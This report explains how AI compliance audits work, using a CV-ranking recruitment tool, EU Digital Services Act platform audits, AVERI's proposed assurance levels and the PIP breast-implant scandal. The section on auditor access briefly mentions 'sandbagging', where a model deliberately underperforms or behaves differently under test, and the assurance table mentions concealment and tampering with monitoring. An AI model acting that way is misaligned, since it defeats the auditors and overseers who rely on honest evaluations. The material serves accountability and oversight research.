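| Classification record | **Change:** apply the Korean definition | **Change:** explain why the tool is neither on the list nor misleading | **No counterpart** for the vendor; the employer decides whether the law covers its use |
| Risk register | **Reuse** most of it in the risk management plan | **No counterpart**, but useful if an authority asks questions | **No counterpart** |
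| Bias test on 3,600 applications | **Change:** repeat with Korean applications | **No counterpart**; repeat with local applications as a precaution | **Change:** an independent auditor calculates impact ratios, including by race or ethnicity |
| Technical documentation | **Reuse** as proof of the measures taken, with a Korean summary | **No counterpart** unless the tool's class changes | **No counterpart**, though the auditor may need parts of it |
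| Instructions for use | **Change:** explain the main criteria and the data in Korean | **Reuse** in translation, voluntarily | **Change:** the employer needs a notice written for candidates |
| Trial of human oversight | **Change:** repeat with Korean recruiters | **No counterpart** | **No counterpart** |
| Logs | **Reuse** as supporting records | **Reuse** if an authority investigates | **Reuse** the format; logs from real use supply the audit data |
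| Incident procedure | **Change:** replace the EU contacts and deadlines with any that apply locally | **Change:** 72 hours or five working days | **No counterpart** |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, if a customer made one | **Change:** adapt it for the voluntary assessment | **No counterpart** for a private employer | **No counterpart** |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | **No counterpart** | **No counterpart** for a low-risk tool | **No counterpart** |

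## Judging whether an audit can be trusted

Most of the CV vendor's customers will read a short document, such as a certificate or an audit report of a few pages, rather than the technical file. They will have to decide how far to rely on that document, and eight questions cover most of what they need to know.

| Question | A useful answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What was in scope? | The scores, the shortlist and the recruiters' screen | Only the vendor's written procedures |
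| Which version? | The release of the tool, the dated language model and the vendor's instructions to it | "The current version" |
| Against which criteria? | Limits that the vendor set before the test | "Industry best practice" |
| With what access? | The auditor ran its own CVs through the tool and read every test report | The auditor saw a presentation |
| By whom? | Named people who know both language models and hiring | Only the name of a firm |
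| Who paid? | The fee, and any other work the auditor does for the vendor | The auditor also designed the vendor's compliance programme |
| How sure is the conclusion? | Sample sizes and confidence intervals | "Fully compliant" |
| What did the auditor leave out? | A list, with reasons | No list |

The last question is the hardest, because the reader has to notice what the audit left out. It helps to compare the audit with a list that the auditor did not write, such as the vendor's risk register, which includes misread CVs, lower scores for women, and recruiters who reject applicants by rank alone. An audit that covers only the scores may be accurate and still leave the other two serious risks unexamined.

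### What each level of access reveals

An auditor with access only to outputs ("black-box" access) submits CVs and looks at the scores. This is enough to measure the gap between men's and women's scores, or to check whether hidden text in a CV changes its rank. The auditor cannot tell from the scores what causes a gap, or whether the vendor ran its bias test four times and reported the best result.

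An auditor needs internal documents and interviews with staff, partly because they can expose unsupported claims. During its first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the social media platform X told its auditor, FTI Consulting, that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but then failed to produce it (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The auditor could not have discovered this by testing only the website.

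An auditor with "white-box" access can inspect a model's parameters and modify the model. This access matters most when a model might behave differently in a test than in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends using it to look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. For the CV-ranking tool, a large and well-chosen set of test CVs is probably better evidence of unequal treatment than anything an auditor could learn from the parameters. The vendor also could not supply the parameters, because it bought the model.

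Companies worry that giving auditors deep access will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments, which would protect those secrets and also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. The technology is young, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used one such system, OpenMined's PySyft, only on small models outside production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

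### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

A customer who receives a certificate also has to judge the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. That general standard forbids certifiers to sell clients advice on the systems they certify, whereas some of New York's bias auditors saw no problem in selling advice on the systems they audited.

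The additions mainly concern competence. A certifier that follows the standard should be able to show that its work is competent, consistent and reliable, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025). Because the market is new, the standard also includes specific criteria for the certifier's staff. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), so a customer can ask whether an accreditation body has assessed a certifier against it.

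The standard covers only the certification of management systems, so a certifier could meet every requirement without running a CV through the vendor's tool.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

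| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly model outputs | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records, interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
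| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

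Brundage and colleagues propose the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. In January 2026 only the first was in use. They thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 and the third in early 2027 at the earliest. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

The levels are useful because similar-sounding audit conclusions can rest on very different work. A typical finding at the first level would be that auditors with three weeks of access to a system's outputs found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly they looked, and auditors at this level mostly rely on what the company tells them about anything they could not check.

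An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company might still advertise a high level as if it were a mark of quality.

AVERI has a stake in audits becoming more common. According to The Decoder, it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who want more accountability.

### The case for self-assessment

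The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and supporters of this approach have good reasons for it. The people who built a CV-ranking tool, for example, know which experiments failed and which shortcuts they took. An outside auditor would need weeks to learn this, and might never think to ask about it.

The company's own engineers can also test faster than outside auditors. Even the advocates of outside audits at AVERI warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. When the supplier replaces its language model, the vendor can repeat the bias test the same afternoon, while an outside firm would first have to find a free week in its schedule.

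An audit at AVERI's cheapest level could cost the vendor as much as all its other initial compliance work, which the Commission estimated at up to €319,000. A small audit of one recruitment tool should be cheaper than an audit of an advanced AI developer, but the cost would still matter to a company with 60 staff.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. If the law required an outside assessment of every high-risk system now, companies would either wait in a queue or buy certificates from people who do not understand the product. Supporters of self-assessment add that the vendor signs for its claims, an authority can inspect them later, and a vendor that makes a false declaration can lose its market.

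### The case for independent assessment

Advocates of outside assessment start from the conflict of interest a company has when it tests its own AI system. A failed test delays a sale, and the company's own employees decide what counts as failing. Without lying, they can choose a cut-off that makes the system look good, or stop looking for faults once the results are good enough. Fortune (2026) sums up Brundage's position as the idea that AI companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework".

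Self-assessments are also hard to compare. Two vendors can define "qualified" differently, set different limits and both report a pass. An employer choosing between them learns more from an auditor who tests both tools on the same job applications.

The third argument is that people such as rejected applicants have to trust somebody who has read the evidence. They will never see it themselves, because much of a technical file is confidential for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues point out that investors rely on financial auditors in the same way.

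Supporters of self-assessment and supporters of independent assessment disagree mainly about incentives. Self-assessment depends on inspectors checking the work later, while independent assessment depends on auditors being willing to criticise the company that pays them. Other EU laws have tested both assumptions.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards in Article 37. Auditors must have technical expertise and no conflicts of interest, and they may not audit the same platform indefinitely. The platform must give them access to data and premises. These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, because the Commission added it to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers,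 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that they often avoided the difficult questions:

- **Scope.** EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations that the Commission was investigating. It argued that the Commission might hold contrary evidence.
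- **Criteria.** EY copied the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" answer to a complaint. Its contract ruled out opinions on what the law means.
- **Testing.** To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected "a submission". The DSA's audit rules expect auditors to justify the size of their samples, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).
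- **Algorithms.** In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms, including those that recommend videos.

The gaps were substantive. For example, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors. In July 2026, the EU found that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). Nobody knows whether a fuller audit would have found this fault in 2024, but parents who read the audit report learned nothing about it.

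In its audit of X, FTI Consulting did give opinions on duties the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and it followed the group's guidance to withhold opinions on duties under investigation. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system.

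The latest round, which platforms began to publish in late November 2026, suggests that capture is not inevitable. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would drive users to less safe sites. Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks, and FTI cannot force it to, because only a regulator can make a company act on an auditor's finding.

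Some of the latest reports have yet to appear, so the best overall figures come from the 2025 round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Reported compliance rose, and some platforms probably did improve, but the figures can't show by how much. The percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so an auditor who reaches no conclusion instead of giving a negative opinion raises the score. X, whose first auditor had been the most critical, received no negative opinions on individual obligations in 2025. Four of the services were also new to the audits. KPMG is also one of the auditors.

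The overall verdicts look much harsher, as 19 of the 23 services received negative opinions. A platform can fail overall because of a few obligations, and X failed because of the number of open investigations. A reader therefore has to read the individual findings.

Those findings are useful. In 43% of the 2025 reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Readers also learned how platforms define vague legal terms.

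The platforms' own risk assessments give little reason to rely on self-assessment instead of audits. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three years of these assessments and found five major gaps, described in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). EPD's *The Digital Services Act* found no meaningful progress between the first two published sets in how platforms deal with threats to elections and public debate. Both reviews come from campaigners for stricter rules. Still, the public learned more from a weak self-assessment followed by a cautious audit than it would have from the self-assessment alone.

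### Breast implants and the limits of outside checks

Medical devices have a longer record of outside assessment. Under the EU's old rules, manufacturers assessed the lowest-risk devices themselves but needed an outside assessor, called a notified body, for riskier ones (GMP Review, 2012). The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, so it needed a notified body and chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

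PIP filled its implants with industrial gel instead of medically approved gel. TÜV Rheinland audited the company regularly during this time, according to Crowell & Moring's *New European Commission Medical Device Safety Initiatives Aimed at Notified Bodies*. The fraud became public in 2010.

The public authorities did no better. According to the French medicines regulator, ANSM (2020), French inspectors found a significant number of faults at PIP in June 2001, accepted the company's answers and planned no further inspections for the following years. TÜV Rheinland did not send its annual reports to ANSM's predecessor from 2002 to 2008.

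The courts then had to decide what the notified body should have done. In July 2015 a French appeal court reversed a 2013 judgment and cleared TÜV Rheinland (Yeo (2015), in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*), but the litigation continued. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections (Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*), even though a manufacturer that knows when the auditor is coming can hide the wrong gel.

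In 2013, the European Commission recommended unannounced factory audits at least once every three years (McGuireWoods (2013)), and these could extend to suppliers. The EU also stopped member states from designating notified bodies by themselves and required experts from the Commission and other countries to join the assessment. National authorities had to monitor the roughly 80 existing bodies regularly (Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013)). A lawyer at Pinsent Masons welcomed the changes but doubted that they alone would prevent further scandals.

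The PIP case shows weaknesses in both independent assessment and self-assessment. An independent assessor visited for years and missed the fraud, and the later state inspections that self-assessment relies on did not happen. The EU responded by making outside assessment stricter rather than returning the task to manufacturers.

### Which approach suits the CV-ranking tool

The vendor's engineers should run most of the tests for faults, because they know the tool and can repeat a test after every change. But self-assessment is a poor way to decide whether a remaining fault, such as the gap between men and women, is acceptable, because the vendor has a conflict of interest.

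An outside audit helps with that decision only if the auditor tests the product and is free to report bad results. The vendor would therefore get more from one narrow test than from a broad review of its procedures. The auditor could choose fresh applications, have its own recruiters judge them, and buy an ordinary subscription without warning the vendor, so that it tests the version customers use.

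The contract matters as much as the method. The fee should not depend on the result, and the auditor should be free to publish its conclusion. A fixed term of several years would make it harder for the vendor to do what X did. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between an audit firm and an AI company. At their third level, they require someone other than the audited company to pay. A regulator or an industry fund could do so, but no such arrangement exists for recruitment tools in the EU.

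### Two conclusions about the same test

Suppose an auditor reruns the vendor's original bias test and gets the same figures. The evidence supports this conclusion:

> We tested the release and language model listed in the annex on 3,600 applications, at the vendor's standard cut-off. Recruiters had judged 500 men and 400 women qualified. The tool left 12% of these men and 20% of these women off the shortlist. The gap of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3.2 to 12.8) exceeds the 5-point limit the vendor set before testing. We did not examine how employers use the shortlist, or whether their applicants resemble those in the test.

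This one overstates it:

> The tool discriminates against women and will cost one in five qualified women an interview.

The second version is shorter and easier to quote, but the test does not support all of it. "Discriminates" suggests that the tool breaks equality law, which is for a court to decide. "Will cost an interview" assumes that recruiters never look below the shortlist, but the auditor did not watch any recruiters. "One in five" is an estimate from 400 women, with an interval of about 16% to 24%, and it may not hold for another employer's applicants or the tool's next release.

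It also attributes every missed woman to the tool's treatment of women. The tool missed 80 qualified women. At the men's miss rate of 12%, it would still have missed 48, so the difference between the men's and women's rates accounts for the other 32.

A favourable result needs the same care. Suppose the vendor corrects the scoring, and the new version misses 78 of the 500 men and 62 of the 400 women, or about 15.6% and 15.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4.9 points in women's favour to 4.7 points in men's favour. The auditor can write that the test found almost no gap and that a gap above the 5-point limit is unlikely, but not that the tool treats men and women equally, as the vendor would like. To rule out a gap of 3 points, the vendor would need a larger test.
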